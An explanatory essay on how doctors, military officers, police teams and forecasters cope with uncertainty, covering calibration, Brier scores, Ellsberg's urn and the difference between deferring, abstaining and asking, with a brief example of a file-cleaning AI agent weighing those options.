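# How experts handle uncertainty, and what it teaches about when an AI should act, ask or defer

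## What is uncertainty, and what can a decision maker do about it?

Uncertainty is doubt that bears on a decision. It can be about the facts, the situation as a whole or which option is best. Researchers who studied army officers arrived at a similar three-way split. Doctors, commanders and forecasters face uncertainty daily and have habits for dealing with it. Economists, statisticians and psychologists have long studied those habits. Uncertainty now concerns engineers too, because AI systems have begun to carry out tasks for people and run into the same kind of doubt.

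A sixty-year-old man comes to an emergency department short of breath. His pulse is 110, and he had a knee operation three weeks ago. He may have a pulmonary embolism, a "sudden and potentially life-threatening blood clot that blocks arteries in the lungs" (American College of Cardiology, *First AHA/ACC acute pulmonary embolism guideline*, 2026). A scan would show the clot but takes an hour. The treatment is an anticoagulant, a drug that slows clotting, which could save him if he has a clot but can cause serious bleeding whether he has one or not. His symptoms have many other possible causes, and fewer than one in ten patients whom doctors evaluate for an embolism turn out to have one (Creager, Barnes and colleagues, *Guideline for the Evaluation and Management of Acute Pulmonary Embolism*, 2026).

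The doctor can act at once by giving the drug. The action threshold is how likely the clot must be for this to be the better choice. It depends on how much harm the drug would do to a patient without a clot, and how much harm a clot would do if left untreated.

She can also gather more information, and some of this takes only a minute. NICE's *Venous thromboembolic diseases* (2020), a guideline from the body that advises the health service in England, has doctors add up a checklist called the Wells score. A pulse above 100 adds 1.5 points and recent surgery another 1.5, so this patient has 3. An embolism counts as likely above 4. But the checklist adds 3 more points if the doctor thinks an embolism is more likely than the alternatives, so her own judgement can raise his score to 6 and make an embolism count as likely. If she puts the probability below half, she can order a D-dimer test, which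 measures a by-product of clots in the blood. Creager and colleagues consider a result under 600 micrograms per litre low enough to skip the scan for a man of his age. Some doubt remains even then, because the accepted failure rate for such tests is 2%.

Other responses need other people or time. She can ask the patient whether he has had a clot before, hand the case to a specialist, or keep him under observation to see whether he gets worse. She can also decline to treat him.

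She can also hedge by taking a step that helps if the clot is there and that she can stop if it is not. For a patient with a likely embolism who cannot be scanned immediately, NICE recommends offering an anticoagulant in the meantime and stopping it if the scan finds no clot. Another committee, Creager and colleagues, is more selective. It calls early treatment reasonable when the suspected clot would fall into the more severe categories and the risk of bleeding is low, and it classes this advice as expert opinion. Hedging also carries a risk, since stopping the drug does not undo a bleed that has already begun.

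Bhise, Rajan and colleagues (2017), in *Defining and Measuring Diagnostic Uncertainty in Medicine*, found much the same responses in the medical literature: a longer interview, more tests, referral, early follow-up, admission to hospital as a precaution, a trial of treatment, or putting the decision off. They add that doctors who manage uncertainty badly can do harm by delaying a diagnosis or by ordering too many tests or treatments.

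### Known odds and unknown odds

The figure of one in ten would give the doctor something like a gambler's odds, provided her patient resembled the people behind the figure. He may not. Most studies of D-dimer strategies excluded patients who were already taking an anticoagulant, so for such a man it is unclear how much comfort a low result should give. When the probabilities of the outcomes are known, the uncertainty is risk. When the probabilities are themselves unknown or disputed, it is ambiguity. (Economists who follow Frank Knight, who drew a similar line in 1921, often keep the word "uncertainty" for unknown odds alone.)

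The decision theorist Ellsberg (1961) distinguished the two in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* using an urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in a proportion the player does not know. The player will draw one ball and can win $100. She first chooses between a bet on red and a bet on black. Then she chooses between a bet that wins on red or yellow and one that wins on black or yellow.

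Most people take red in the first choice and black or yellow in the second. Each choice looks sensible because it picks the bet with known odds (30 in 90, then 60 in 90), but no set of probabilities fits both. Someone who prefers red to black in the first choice behaves as if red were more likely than black. Yellow wins in both of the later bets, so someone who prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" behaves as if black were more likely than red.

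Ellsberg's explanation was that people weigh their best guess against the worst case. The table shows each bet's average winnings if black and yellow are equally common, its average winnings under the least favourable mixture, and a blend that gives those two averages equal weight.

| Bet wins on | Best guess | Worst case | Equal blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $33 | $33 | $33 |
| Black | $33 | $0 | $17 |
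| Red or yellow | $67 | $33 | $50 |
| Black or yellow | $67 | $67 | $67 |

The blend ranks a bet on red above a bet on black, and a bet on black or yellow above a bet on red or yellow, which is the usual pattern of choices. As Ellsberg put it, people who choose this way act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates imply, though they do not expect the worst.

Whether they are making a mistake is still debated. The statistician Leonard Savage had held that a rational person's choices should always fit some set of probabilities, however uncertain the world. He also held that the test of such a rule is whether a person wants to obey it after thinking about it. By that test, Ellsberg's urn was a problem for Savage's rule, because some of the theorists who considered the bets, including Savage himself, understood the rule, saw that they had broken it, and kept their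 choices. A minority of people deliberately prefer the unknown odds, and Ellsberg thought them no less reasonable.

This kind of caution gives the doctor limited guidance, because her decision depends on which worst case she dwells on. She gives the drug if she dwells on what could happen to the man without it, and withholds it if she dwells on the harm it could do him.

### What more information can settle

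Suppose somebody empties the urn, counts forty black balls and twenty yellow ones, and puts them all back. The ambiguity is gone, because a bet on black now has a known 40 in 90 chance of winning, but the next draw is as uncertain as before. Statisticians call uncertainty that more knowledge could remove epistemic, and the chance that remains aleatory, from the Latin for a dice player.

The scan addresses uncertainty that can be removed, because the man either has a clot or does not. Whether the drug will make him bleed seems more a matter of chance, like the draw of a ball. But some of what looks like chance can be predicted. Kidney disease raises the risk of bleeding, so a blood test of his kidneys would make bleeding a little easier to predict. The value of information is the improvement in the expected result that comes from learning something before deciding. It is zero if the doctor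 would do the same thing whatever she found. Creager and colleagues apply this reasoning when they suggest an ultrasound of the legs for some patients with a confirmed embolism, including those whose treatment would change if a clot were found there.

A doctor could know every probability in a case and still not know which course is right, because that also depends on what the patient wants. Two patients with identical test results may disagree about whether a bleed in the brain is worse than anything a clot could do to them. NICE expects clinicians to weigh its recommendations alongside the patient's needs, preferences and values. One of the classifications that Bhise and colleagues review lists doubt about what is best for a particular patient separately from doubt about the research evidence. The doctor can ask the patient, but a frightened patient may not have made up his mind, and then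 the doctor has to help him form a preference.

### How good is a stated confidence?

Bhise and colleagues propose defining diagnostic uncertainty as a clinician's subjective perception that she cannot accurately explain the patient's problem. This definition captures how doubt feels, but it implies that a doctor who is sure and wrong has no uncertainty. To judge her confidence, we have to compare it with what turns out to be true, which we can do in two ways.

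Calibration is how closely a person's stated confidence matches how often they are right, so if they are well calibrated, about 80% of the claims they hold with 80% confidence turn out to be true. Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to the cases one gets right than to those one gets wrong, and a person can have either without the other.

Imagine two doctors who see the same five breathless patients and agree on every diagnosis. Three of the five diagnoses turn out to be right. Each doctor had also forecast the percentage chance that each diagnosis was right. Because breathlessness has many possible causes, even the most likely one can have a probability well below 50%.

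| Patient | Diagnosis | Doctor A's confidence | Squared error | Doctor B's confidence | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 60% | 0.16 | 90% | 0.01 |
| 2 | Right | 60% | 0.16 | 80% | 0.04 |
| 3 | Right | 60% | 0.16 | 70% | 0.09 |
| 4 | Wrong | 60% | 0.36 | 30% | 0.09 |
| 5 | Wrong | 60% | 0.36 | 20% | 0.04 |
| Average | | | 0.24 | | 0.054 |

The averages in the bottom row are Brier scores, after Glenn Brier, who proposed the measure in 1950. For N forecasts the formula is

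Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the claim proved true and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

Doctor A is perfectly calibrated, because she said 60% five times and three of the five diagnoses were right. But suppose the hospital has one specialist to spare and wants to send him the diagnoses most likely to be wrong. Doctor A's forecasts can't help it choose, because she gave every diagnosis the same probability. If the hospital sent him every case with a forecast below 50%, it would send none using Doctor A's forecasts and exactly the two wrong diagnoses using Doctor B's.

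If Doctor B became timid and halved all her figures, to 45, 40, 35, 15 and 10%, she would still rank the right diagnoses above the wrong ones, so her discrimination would be unchanged. But her average confidence would be 29%, when 60% of her diagnoses were right. Her Brier score would worsen to about 0.22, close to Doctor A's, and the 50% rule would send all five patients to the specialist. Because the Brier score combines discrimination and calibration, it helps to report them separately as well. In practice, five cases would be far too few to establish anyone's calibration.

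Forecasters also get their best expected Brier score by stating the probability they believe, which matters whenever people or machines are rewarded for their forecasts. If a doctor believes that the probability is q and states p, her expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is the penalty for misstating her belief, and it is zero only when p equals q. The second term comes from chance, and she can't lower it by changing her forecast. A doctor who believes 70% can expect a score of 0.21 if she says so, and 0.30 if she claims to be certain.

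### Deferring, abstaining and asking

A doctor who does not trust her own judgement in a case can defer, abstain or seek clarification. These are easy to confuse because in all three she does not decide immediately. Deferring means passing the decision to someone else. Abstaining means declining to answer or act, whether or not anyone else takes over. Seeking clarification means asking for missing information while keeping the decision.

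A doctor who calls a lung specialist is seeking clarification if she asks how the specialist reads the scan and then chooses the treatment herself, but she is deferring if the specialist takes charge of the patient. When she defers, the specialist becomes responsible for the result, which then depends on the specialist's judgment instead of hers. Deferring therefore helps only if the specialist is more likely to be right or has information she lacks. (Medical writers sometimes use "defer" to mean putting a decision off, which is a form of waiting.) Abstaining can also leave the patient at risk, even though it may look safe because the doctor takes no action that could go wrong. If he has a clot and nobody else treats him, he goes untreated.

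When an AI system only answers questions, a person decides whether to act on the answer. An agent carries out a task through a series of actions with tools, without a person in between, so its position is closer to the doctor's. Suppose a user tells an agent to clear the old files off a company's server, and the agent finds a folder that nobody has opened for two years and that may hold the only copy of the accounts. The agent can delete the folder or search for another copy first. It can ask the user, which is clarification, or leave the choice to the administrator responsible for the backups, which is deferral. It can also move the folder to an archive for a month, which is a hedge, or stop work, which is abstention.

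The agent faces both sorts of doubt. It does not know whether a second copy exists, which is a question of fact that a search may settle, or whether the user meant the accounts when he wrote "old files", which is a question about what he wants. His instruction is unclear because "old" has several readings, and the task is underspecified because he did not say what to do with files that have no backup. A deletion may be as hard to reverse as a bleed, but delay has a downside too. The agent also faces the choice again at each new folder, perhaps hundreds of times in one job. If it asks every time, the user might as well do the work himself, but if it never asks, each step depends on its earlier guesses.

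## What do experienced people do when they are unsure?

The doctor with the breathless patient could respond in half a dozen ways, from treating him at once to handing him over. Psychologists have studied which of these responses experienced people choose, and whether the choice depends on the kind of doubt they have, mostly by asking them. In *Coping with Uncertainty*, Lipshitz and Strauss (1997) collected written accounts from 102 students at the Israel Defense Forces' command and staff college, where most students are male officers ranking from captain to lieutenant colonel. Each student described a decision under uncertainty from their own service.

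### What officers remember doing

The officers wrote before the start of a course in decision-making, so that the course would not influence their accounts, and the instructions defined neither "decision-making" nor "uncertainty". For the analysis, Lipshitz and Strauss defined uncertainty as "a sense of doubt that blocks or delays action". This definition leaves out doubts that did not slow an officer down and occasions when he should have had doubts but had none.

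Strauss assigned each doubt in every account to one of 16 types and each response to one of 12 tactics. She and Lipshitz had built both lists from earlier research and a trial run on 25 other accounts. A second reader, who did not know the research questions, independently sorted 40 of the accounts. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.83 for the doubts and 0.93 for the responses, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

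An officer who does not know how many soldiers hold a hill lacks information. If he has plenty of reports but they fit both an attack and a retreat, or if the situation is new to him or changes too fast to follow, he has an inadequate understanding. If he understands the situation but two plans look equally good, he faces undifferentiated alternatives. Inadequate understanding was the most common, accounting for 54 of the 122 doubts in the accounts, compared with 36 for lack of information and 32 for undifferentiated alternatives. Only a third of the doubts were about the outcomes of the officer's options. The rest were about the situation or his role in it, which textbook problems usually specify at the start.

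Lipshitz and Strauss distinguish five ways of coping with uncertainty. An officer can reduce it by gathering facts, asking for advice or falling back on standard procedures. He can use assumption-based reasoning, filling a gap with a belief that fits the known facts and giving it up if new evidence contradicts it. He can weigh the pros and cons of his options. He can prepare for things to go wrong, which they call forestalling. Or he can suppress the doubt by ignoring it, following a hunch without much justification or taking a gamble.

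In 26 of the 28 cases of hedging, the officer prepared a response to a particular danger. In the other two, one officer improved his general readiness and one avoided an irreversible step.

Experienced people can act on an assumption and still guard against its being wrong. Cohen, Tolcott and McIntyre (1987), whom Lipshitz and Strauss quote, studied how fighter pilots dealt with uncertain threats. When sensors confirmed a threat but could not identify it, the pilots assumed the worst, because it was likely to be a new and more dangerous system. When sensors could not confirm a threat at all, pilots tended to assume there was none, since avoiding it would almost certainly have exposed the aircraft to other, known threats. Even then they might speed up the plan, which limited the danger if the assumption was wrong.

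The table shows how often the officers' first response to each kind of doubt took each form.

| First response | Lack of information (36) | Inadequate understanding (54) | Undifferentiated alternatives (32) | All doubts (122) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction | 19% | 37% | 9% | 25% |
| Assumption-based reasoning | 33% | 24% | 6% | 22% |
| Hedging | 22% | 24% | 22% | 23% |
| Weighing pros and cons | 11% | 7% | 47% | 19% |
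| Suppression | 14% | 7% | 16% | 11% |

The officers' responses varied with the kind of doubt they had, by more than chance would explain. Officers who did not understand a situation tended to look for information or advice, while those torn between two options tended to weigh them. Hedging was about equally common across all kinds of doubt.

The pattern is less striking than it looks. More than half of the statistical association comes from the row for weighing pros and cons. The link between weighing pros and cons and facing evenly matched plans is close to true by definition, because an officer can hardly describe two such plans without describing their merits. The link between missing information and assumptions is also weaker than Lipshitz and Strauss report. They say officers who lacked understanding used assumption-based reasoning in 4% of cases, but their own count of 13 cases in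 54 makes it 24%. So officers made assumptions about a third of the time when they lacked information and about a quarter of the time when they could not make sense of a situation.

Lipshitz and Strauss looked more closely at 25 dilemmas. In 15 of them, the officer took the option with more advantages or fewer drawbacks. In five, he took a less favorable option, saying that he had decided to take a risk or to go ahead no matter what. In the remaining five, the existing options had only drawbacks or an even mix of good and bad, and he devised a new one.

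People often misremember how they reached a decision, and Lipshitz and Strauss concede that the officers' accounts are unlikely to describe the events accurately. They treat the accounts instead as evidence of how officers think about uncertainty. The officers also chose which decision to describe, and they wrote for the instructor of a course they were about to take, so they had little reason to admit to suppressing uncertainty, for example by tossing a coin. The 11% figure for suppression is therefore probably too low. No account came from an officer who was at a complete loss, and Lipshitz and Strauss suspect that suppression is more common among such people.

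### From habits to a sequence

Lipshitz and Strauss put the five responses in an order that later researchers call RAWFS, after the responses' initials (the F stands for forestalling). The officer first tries to make sense of the situation. If he succeeds, he considers a course of action and, if he has time, imagines carrying it out. If he can't make sense of it, he looks for more information, and if there is none, he makes assumptions. When this leaves him with two or more acceptable options, he weighs their pros and cons. If he still can't choose, or never finds an acceptable option, he looks for a new one or, as a last resort, suppresses the doubt. He can hedge at any point. He can also start partway through, so an officer who already understands the situation but is torn between two plans starts by weighing them.

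Lipshitz and Strauss offer the order as a hypothesis, because they analysed only the first response to each doubt. The accounts therefore show how officers tend to respond first to each kind of doubt, but not what they try next if that fails. The argument for the order is that it fits several earlier models of decision-making.

Lipshitz and Strauss summarise the standard advice of decision theory as "reduce, quantify and plug". A decision maker should reduce uncertainty by searching thoroughly, quantify whatever doubt is left and plug the number into a formula that picks an option. Lipshitz and Strauss accept that experts need judgement and ingenuity to do this well, but they object that it often requires things people do not have. More information may be unavailable, or so misleading that it is worthless. Nobody knows how to calculate a probability for many of the things people are unsure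 about, and people translate the same verbal expression of doubt into very different numbers. Lipshitz and Strauss also cite an experiment in which using numerical estimates made decisions worse.

None of the officers reported putting a number on their uncertainty. Reduction and weighing, the two responses that resemble the standard advice, together made up 43% of the total. Lipshitz and Strauss also think the response should depend mainly on the kind of uncertainty, rather than on the amount, as in the standard approach.

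Officers might still make better decisions if they calculated the odds. Lipshitz and Strauss call the officers' habits adaptive because the responses suit the doubts, and want training programmes to teach novices what experienced people do instead of the lessons of decision research. But they did not compare how the decisions turned out, so they cannot show that officers who made assumptions did better than those who searched for longer or worked out the odds.

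They also quote and disagree with the psychologist Robyn Dawes (1988), who held that people commonly deal with uncertainty by ignoring it completely or by inventing some higher rationale to explain it. The officers' accounts cannot settle this dispute, because an officer who had ignored his uncertainty completely would be unlikely to remember the episode as a decision under uncertainty.

Organisations can suppress doubt too, sometimes by appearing to study it. Devons (1961), whom Lipshitz and Strauss also cite, wondered why Britain's National Coal Board published volumes of statistics to support its plans when the figures did little to reduce the uncertainty. He compared the statistics to magic and divination, which let a society make an important decision when it has no rational basis for one. Lipshitz and Strauss count this use of statistics as suppression, although to outsiders it looks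 like a thorough search for information.

### Recognising a situation, and noticing that it does not fit

An officer who makes sense of the situation straight away may never need the rest of the sequence. The psychologist Gary Klein described how this works in his recognition-primed decision model, which grew out of his studies of fire commanders. An experienced commander recognises a situation as a familiar type, so he knows the usual course of action, which cues matter and what to expect next. He then imagines carrying out that action in the current situation. If he foresees no serious problem, he goes ahead. Otherwise, he adapts the plan or thinks of another. He considers one option at a time and takes the first that is good enough.

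*Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993) describes a commander who arrives at a four-storey apartment building and sees no smoke or flames at the front. He walks round the side and sees through a basement window that the laundry chute is on fire and the flames have reached the basement ceiling. He sends his crew to the first and second floors to put the fire out from above with hoses, which makes sense for a fire that is still low in the building.

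The crew then report that the fire has already spread above the second floor. The commander returns to the front of the building, which had looked clear, and sees smoke pouring from the eaves. Neither fact fits a basement fire. To explain both, the fire must have climbed the laundry chute to the fourth floor and run along the corridor from the back of the building to the front. He calls for a second unit and tells his crew to stop fighting the fire and search for people room by room. They get everyone out. The second unit arrives within ten minutes, but the fire guts the building.

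According to Klein, the commander noticed his mistake because he had a definite expectation that events could contradict. A newcomer with no clear idea of where the fire should be would have had less reason to be surprised by smoke at the eaves. The commander also changed his aim from saving the building to saving the people in it. Klein and colleagues argue that an analyst could force such a case into the standard form, with a fixed list of options and a score for each, but would lose something by doing so. The options that mattered changed after he arrived because he revised his view of the fire.

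In a case from the same book, recognition failed for more than a month. A 45-year-old banker woke with agonising pain in the lower left side of his face. A hospital doctor suspected work stress. A dentist replaced two deteriorating fillings on the lower right side, and when the attacks continued, another dental specialist did a root canal on a third tooth. Finally, a neurologist diagnosed trigeminal neuralgia, a disorder of a facial nerve, within five minutes. The banker was free of pain two weeks after starting a drug for it.

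All of these people had long training, and most of them found a problem of the sort they were trained to find. Each failed treatment was a sign that the diagnosis did not fit, like the smoke at the eaves, but it led to more dental work before a new explanation. Experts quickly recognize the kinds of cases they know well, as the neurologist did. Two well-chosen stories cannot show how reliably experts can tell when a case is not one of those kinds.

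Experienced surgeons can do much of an operation almost automatically. Moulton and colleagues, in *Slowing Down When You Should* (2007), argued that part of a surgeon's expertise is switching from routine to full attention at the right moment. When they later interviewed surgeons and observed operations, they found that surgeons planned some of these switches beforehand and made others in response to something unexpected. A surgeon might stop altogether, cut out distractions or concentrate harder. Interviews capture the warning signs surgeons noticed better than the ones they missed, since a surgeon who missed one may have nothing to report.

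### Watching a police team decide

In *Coping with uncertainty*, van den Heuvel, Alison and Power (2012) avoided relying on memory by filming police officers while they made decisions. Sixteen officers from forces in the north-west of the UK took part in a hostage exercise on two consecutive nights. Volunteers played hostage takers holding four people on a bus in a tunnel. The researchers focused on meetings between the incident commander, who made the strategic decisions, and the negotiator coordinator, who advised him and relayed messages to and from the negotiators.

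They sorted what was said in these meetings by the stage of the decision and the way of coping. They added reflection-in-action, an idea from the philosopher Donald Schön, to the five responses in the sequence. It means revising one's view of a situation while it is still unfolding, by looking back at what one has done and how the situation changed in response. They cite earlier research in which experienced surgeons who examined their previous decisions from a third-person perspective made better-informed judgements in surgery.

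While the officers were working out what was going on, 35% of their coded statements sought to reduce the uncertainty, mostly by asking for information or advice. Another 26% reflected on earlier moves, and 24% made assumptions. During planning, assumptions rose to 47%, often because the officers were imagining how the hostage takers would react, and 24% of statements weighed pros and cons. When carrying out a plan, they mainly relied on existing plans and standard procedures (45%) or hedged (32%). For example, the commander hedged by having the option of a getaway car prepared without yet agreeing to provide one.

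The officers roughly followed the order that Lipshitz and Strauss proposed, first gathering information, then making assumptions and weighing options. But they were already making assumptions while they assessed the situation, and at the end they returned to reducing uncertainty by using standard procedures. The proposed order describes a tendency rather than steps that experts complete one at a time.

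Some discussions stalled. When the commander and the coordinator considered whether to ask for hostages to be released, they alternated between requesting more information and making assumptions about the hostage takers, and reached no decision for the time being. Van den Heuvel and colleagues call this redundant deliberation. It happened in a minority of discussions, and it shows that the sensible habit of looking for more information can delay a decision when nobody can supply it. Suppression was even rarer, accounting for 4% of statements in the first stage and none afterwards. The officers who did it put off the decision.

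Both teams ended the siege peacefully within the four hours allowed. We can learn little from this about which habits helped, because van den Heuvel and colleagues did not assess the quality of the decisions and had no failed team for comparison. They studied only two teams, both in the same scenario, and two independent raters agreed less closely (kappa was about 0.70) than the readers of the Israeli accounts did.

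Recorded conversation is also biased, because it captures officers asking for advice but misses those who quietly ignore a doubt. Van den Heuvel and colleagues accept that the officers may have asked for so much advice partly because they had colleagues in the room.

### How doctors wait, refer and ask

Unlike the police commander in the hostage siege, general practitioners can sometimes leave a problem to resolve itself, because many illnesses get better without a doctor's help. Few of the patients they see with vague symptoms have a serious disease, and they can't investigate everything. *Facing uncertainty in primary care* (Dreher, Scharli and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Han and colleagues (2021), who found that physicians use some strategies to reduce uncertainty and others to tolerate it and limit its effects. They suggest that humility, flexibility and openness may help physicians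 accept uncertainty that they cannot or should not remove.

Doctors can reduce uncertainty with tests and referrals, or they can wait. In watchful waiting, the doctor checks that nothing points to immediate danger, leaves the diagnosis open and looks again later. Some doctors call this using the "test of time", because an illness that does not clear up often becomes easier to identify. To protect the patient in the meantime, the doctor explains which changes mean he should come back and how soon, which is called safety-netting. This works only if the illness develops slowly enough and the patient notices the change and comes back. Waiting is a bad choice for a suspected clot in the lungs, because the patient might collapse before there is any other clear sign that the doctor was wrong.

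Dreher and colleagues interviewed 22 trainees in general practice in the German state of Baden-Württemberg in 2025. The trainees described waiting while they watched for warning signs, booking follow-up appointments, ordering tests, referring patients to specialists and asking their trainers or colleagues. One said a doctor might tell a patient that there was no sign of acute danger, that they would leave the question open for now and that they would meet again to see how things developed. Trainees wanted to be this open but feared that patients would take it for incompetence.

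Several trainees had learned a different habit in hospital, where doctors used extensive tests to remove as much uncertainty as possible. One trainee thought this was impractical outside hospital, both for patients and for the health system. Each extra test also adds another chance of a false alarm. Trainees who were new to general practice tended to test and refer more, while those with more experience were more willing to accept that waiting and a follow-up appointment were enough.

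Dreher and colleagues interviewed each trainee once, so the study compares different people and doesn't track how any of them changed. The trainees had spent an average of only 1.2 years in general practice, although seven of the 22 had already qualified in another specialty. Their accounts are closer to how doctors learn to handle uncertainty than to how experts handle it.

Research on qualified doctors is thin as well. For *Managing diagnostic uncertainty in primary care* (2017), Alam, Cheraghi-Sohi and colleagues searched 16 databases for studies up to July 2015 and found ten, mostly of low to moderate quality. Three described safety-netting, particularly waiting to see how symptoms developed. In others, doctors tried to learn more about the patient's life, talked to colleagues or worked with a provisional diagnosis. Alam and colleagues could not say which of these works best. The only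 training programme they found had doctors discuss their own difficult cases in small groups. Ninety-eight clinicians kept attending, but its evaluators reported no effect on how well they managed uncertainty. Watchful waiting may well be a good habit, but its use in general practice is based more on professional experience than on studies of this kind.

Hospital trainees have senior doctors close by and rely on them heavily. For *A typology of uncertainty derived from an analysis of critical incidents*, Hamui-Sutton, Vives-Varela and colleagues (2015) asked 120 family medicine residents in Mexico City what they had done the last time they faced each of 45 difficult situations. The residents had consulted a senior physician in 49% of the situations they had experienced, decided without consulting anyone in 9%, and delegated the matter in 3%. The answers don't show who made the decision after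 a consultation, so the residents may have deferred to the senior physician in some of the 49% and sought clarification in others.

Like the Israeli officers, the residents responded differently to different kinds of doubt. They consulted a senior physician in 65% of situations when they lacked knowledge, but in only 35% when the difficulty lay in the hospital's resources or rules. In the latter cases, they followed clinical guidelines (13%) or decided alone (14%) more often than when they lacked knowledge. This seems reasonable, because a senior doctor probably knows what the resident doesn't, but may be no better able to get a drug the hospital lacks.

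Hamui-Sutton and colleagues found no fixed order in these responses, but they discuss an earlier study by Farnan and colleagues (2008) that did find one among residents in Chicago. Those residents went first to the medical literature, then to their peers, then to more senior trainees, and only as a last resort to the physician in charge of the patient, who was best placed to settle the doubt. Farnan and colleagues warned that following this order could delay the patient's treatment.

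Before designing the questionnaire, Hamui-Sutton and colleagues asked another 128 residents to write about an unexpected event that had left them unsure what to do. Most of the accounts that mentioned the effect on the patient reported a good one (89% in one passage of the paper, about 80% in another). Little of this research reports outcomes, and here the residents chose the incidents and judged the results themselves, so any who had harmed a patient had good reason to write about something else.

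A few researchers have observed doctors directly, with less flattering results. In a study by Seaburn and colleagues (2005), which Alam and colleagues review, actors with ambiguous symptoms visited 23 American doctors unannounced. Some doctors acknowledged the uncertainty and asked more questions. Others ignored it, gave premature diagnoses and didn't address the patient's concerns directly. Alam and colleagues contradict themselves about which reaction was more common, so we can't tell from their account how often each occurred. Griffiths and colleagues (2005) analysed recordings of British health professionals and found that some obscured the uncertainty by giving patients a tidy account of the evidence. People seldom mention suppressing uncertainty in these ways when they describe their own decisions.

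Experience seems to make uncertainty easier to bear. In a Finnish survey cited by Alam and colleagues, 54% of general practitioners with more than five years' experience said they tolerated uncertainty well, compared with 26% of those with less. German doctors who found uncertainty harder to tolerate also reported ordering more tests. But a questionnaire about tolerance can't show whether a doctor who is at ease with uncertainty has learned which patients can safely wait or has simply stopped worrying about them.

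## Do experts know when they are likely to be wrong?

Researchers can test this by asking professionals how sure they are of particular judgements and then checking whether they were right. In 2013, Meyer and colleagues asked 118 general internists in the United States, doctors who treat adults for a wide range of illnesses, to each diagnose four written cases online, two easier and two harder. The information came in stages, starting with the patient's history and ending with the test that would settle the diagnosis. After each stage, the doctors named up to three possible diagnoses and rated their confidence in them from 0 to 10.

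The doctors got 55.3% of the easier cases right and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. If we read the ratings as rough percentages, the doctors were about 17 percentage points too confident on the easier cases and 58 points too confident on the harder ones.

Before the last stage, Meyer and colleagues asked the doctors what further help they would want. The more confident doctors asked for fewer tests. On the harder cases, doctors asked for reference materials more often. But they generally did not ask for more tests or consultations, according to *Bold and Wrong*, an article on the study that quotes its co-author Hardeep Singh. A doctor who uses a reference book still makes the decision herself, and she has to suspect the right thing before she can look it up. A colleague might catch a mistake she doesn't suspect, but she is unlikely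 to consult one if she feels almost as sure as usual. A hospital that relied on doctors to hand over the cases they felt unsure about could miss many of their worst mistakes.

The study probably makes doctors look worse than they are in a clinic. It included only two hard cases, both very hard, and a doctor with a real patient can reconsider when the treatment doesn't work.

Doctors have also misjudged probabilities with real patients. *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 2009; first published in 1981) found that doctors at an outpatient clinic overestimated the probability that patients had pneumonia. Yet the doctors gave sensible weight to the presence or absence of each symptom, and they seemed to take proper account of how common pneumonia was. They apparently knew what made one patient more likely than another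 to have it. Some of the overestimation may be caution, because missing a case of pneumonia is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray. A doctor who raises her estimate for that reason has confused how likely the disease is with how bad it would be to miss it.

These estimates affected patients' care. In *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment*, Christensen-Szalanski found that doctors were more likely to order an X-ray when they thought pneumonia more probable. Most seemed to act once the probability passed a threshold, but their thresholds differed widely, so two doctors who agreed on the probability might treat the same patient differently.

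### Forecasting the weather and world affairs

Weather forecasters have a much better record. The National Weather Service in the United States has attached probabilities to its public rain forecasts since 1965, so its forecasters state their doubt as a number every day and soon see whether it rains. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, described results from both routine and experimental forecasts in the United States. They concluded that forecasters could give reliable probabilities for rain and for the day's highest and lowest temperatures. ("Reliability" is another word for calibration.)

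Political experts did worse in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's long study of their forecasts, *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) summarises his results. The experts beat undergraduates, but even the best of them did far worse than the better statistical models. They were overconfident, and experience made no difference to their accuracy.

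Mandel and Barnes then examined a group that one might expect to have the same trouble. They scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian intelligence analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. In one, an analyst put the chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months at 1 in 10. The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of their forecasts, and their average Brier score was 0.074, where 0 is perfect. Mandel and Barnes split this score into three parts:

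Brier score = variance of outcomes − discrimination + calibration error

0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

The analysts would have scored 0.240, the variance, if they had given every event the same probability, equal to the share of all the events that occurred. They improved on that by 0.182 because they gave higher probabilities to events that happened than to events that did not. That improvement is 76% of the variance, compared with about 20% for the best forecasters in Tetlock's study. Calibration error added 0.016 back to the analysts' score. The square root of that error, about 13 percentage points, is a typical gap between the probability an analyst stated and how often such events occurred. The gap was a quarter smaller than in Tetlock's study.

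Most of the analysts' calibration error came from underconfidence. Mandel and Barnes corrected for this by moving the forecasts away from the middle, for example from 75% to 90% and from 25% to 10%, which cut the typical gap to under 5 points. But they tested the correction on the same forecasts they had used to work it out, and they advise other organisations to study their own records before copying it. The correction also turned every forecast of 90% into a certainty, which improved the average but would give a minister no warning that such a forecast could be wrong.

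The analysts were more underconfident when a question was harder or mattered more to policy makers. In most studies, people are more overconfident on harder questions, as the internists were. Mandel and Barnes think accountability may explain the difference. The analysts had to defend their forecasts to managers and knew the consequences they would face for a mistake on an important issue, whereas Tetlock's experts knew that researchers would analyse their forecasts anonymously and in bulk. This is plausible, but the study had no comparison group of analysts who didn't have to defend their forecasts. Managers also reviewed each forecast, often after the analyst had consulted other officials, so the results reflect how well an organisation judged its own uncertainty more than how well any one person did.

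The comparison with Tetlock's experts is also loose, because the two groups answered different questions and the analysts wrote their own. About a fifth of the numerical forecasts were too vague to score as right or wrong. Counting these with partial scores raised the average Brier score only to 0.090. In a second study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), Mandel and Barnes examined 3,622 forecasts and scored 2,013 that analysts had expressed in words such as "likely". They again found very good calibration with some underconfidence, and no sign that easy topics explained the good calibration.

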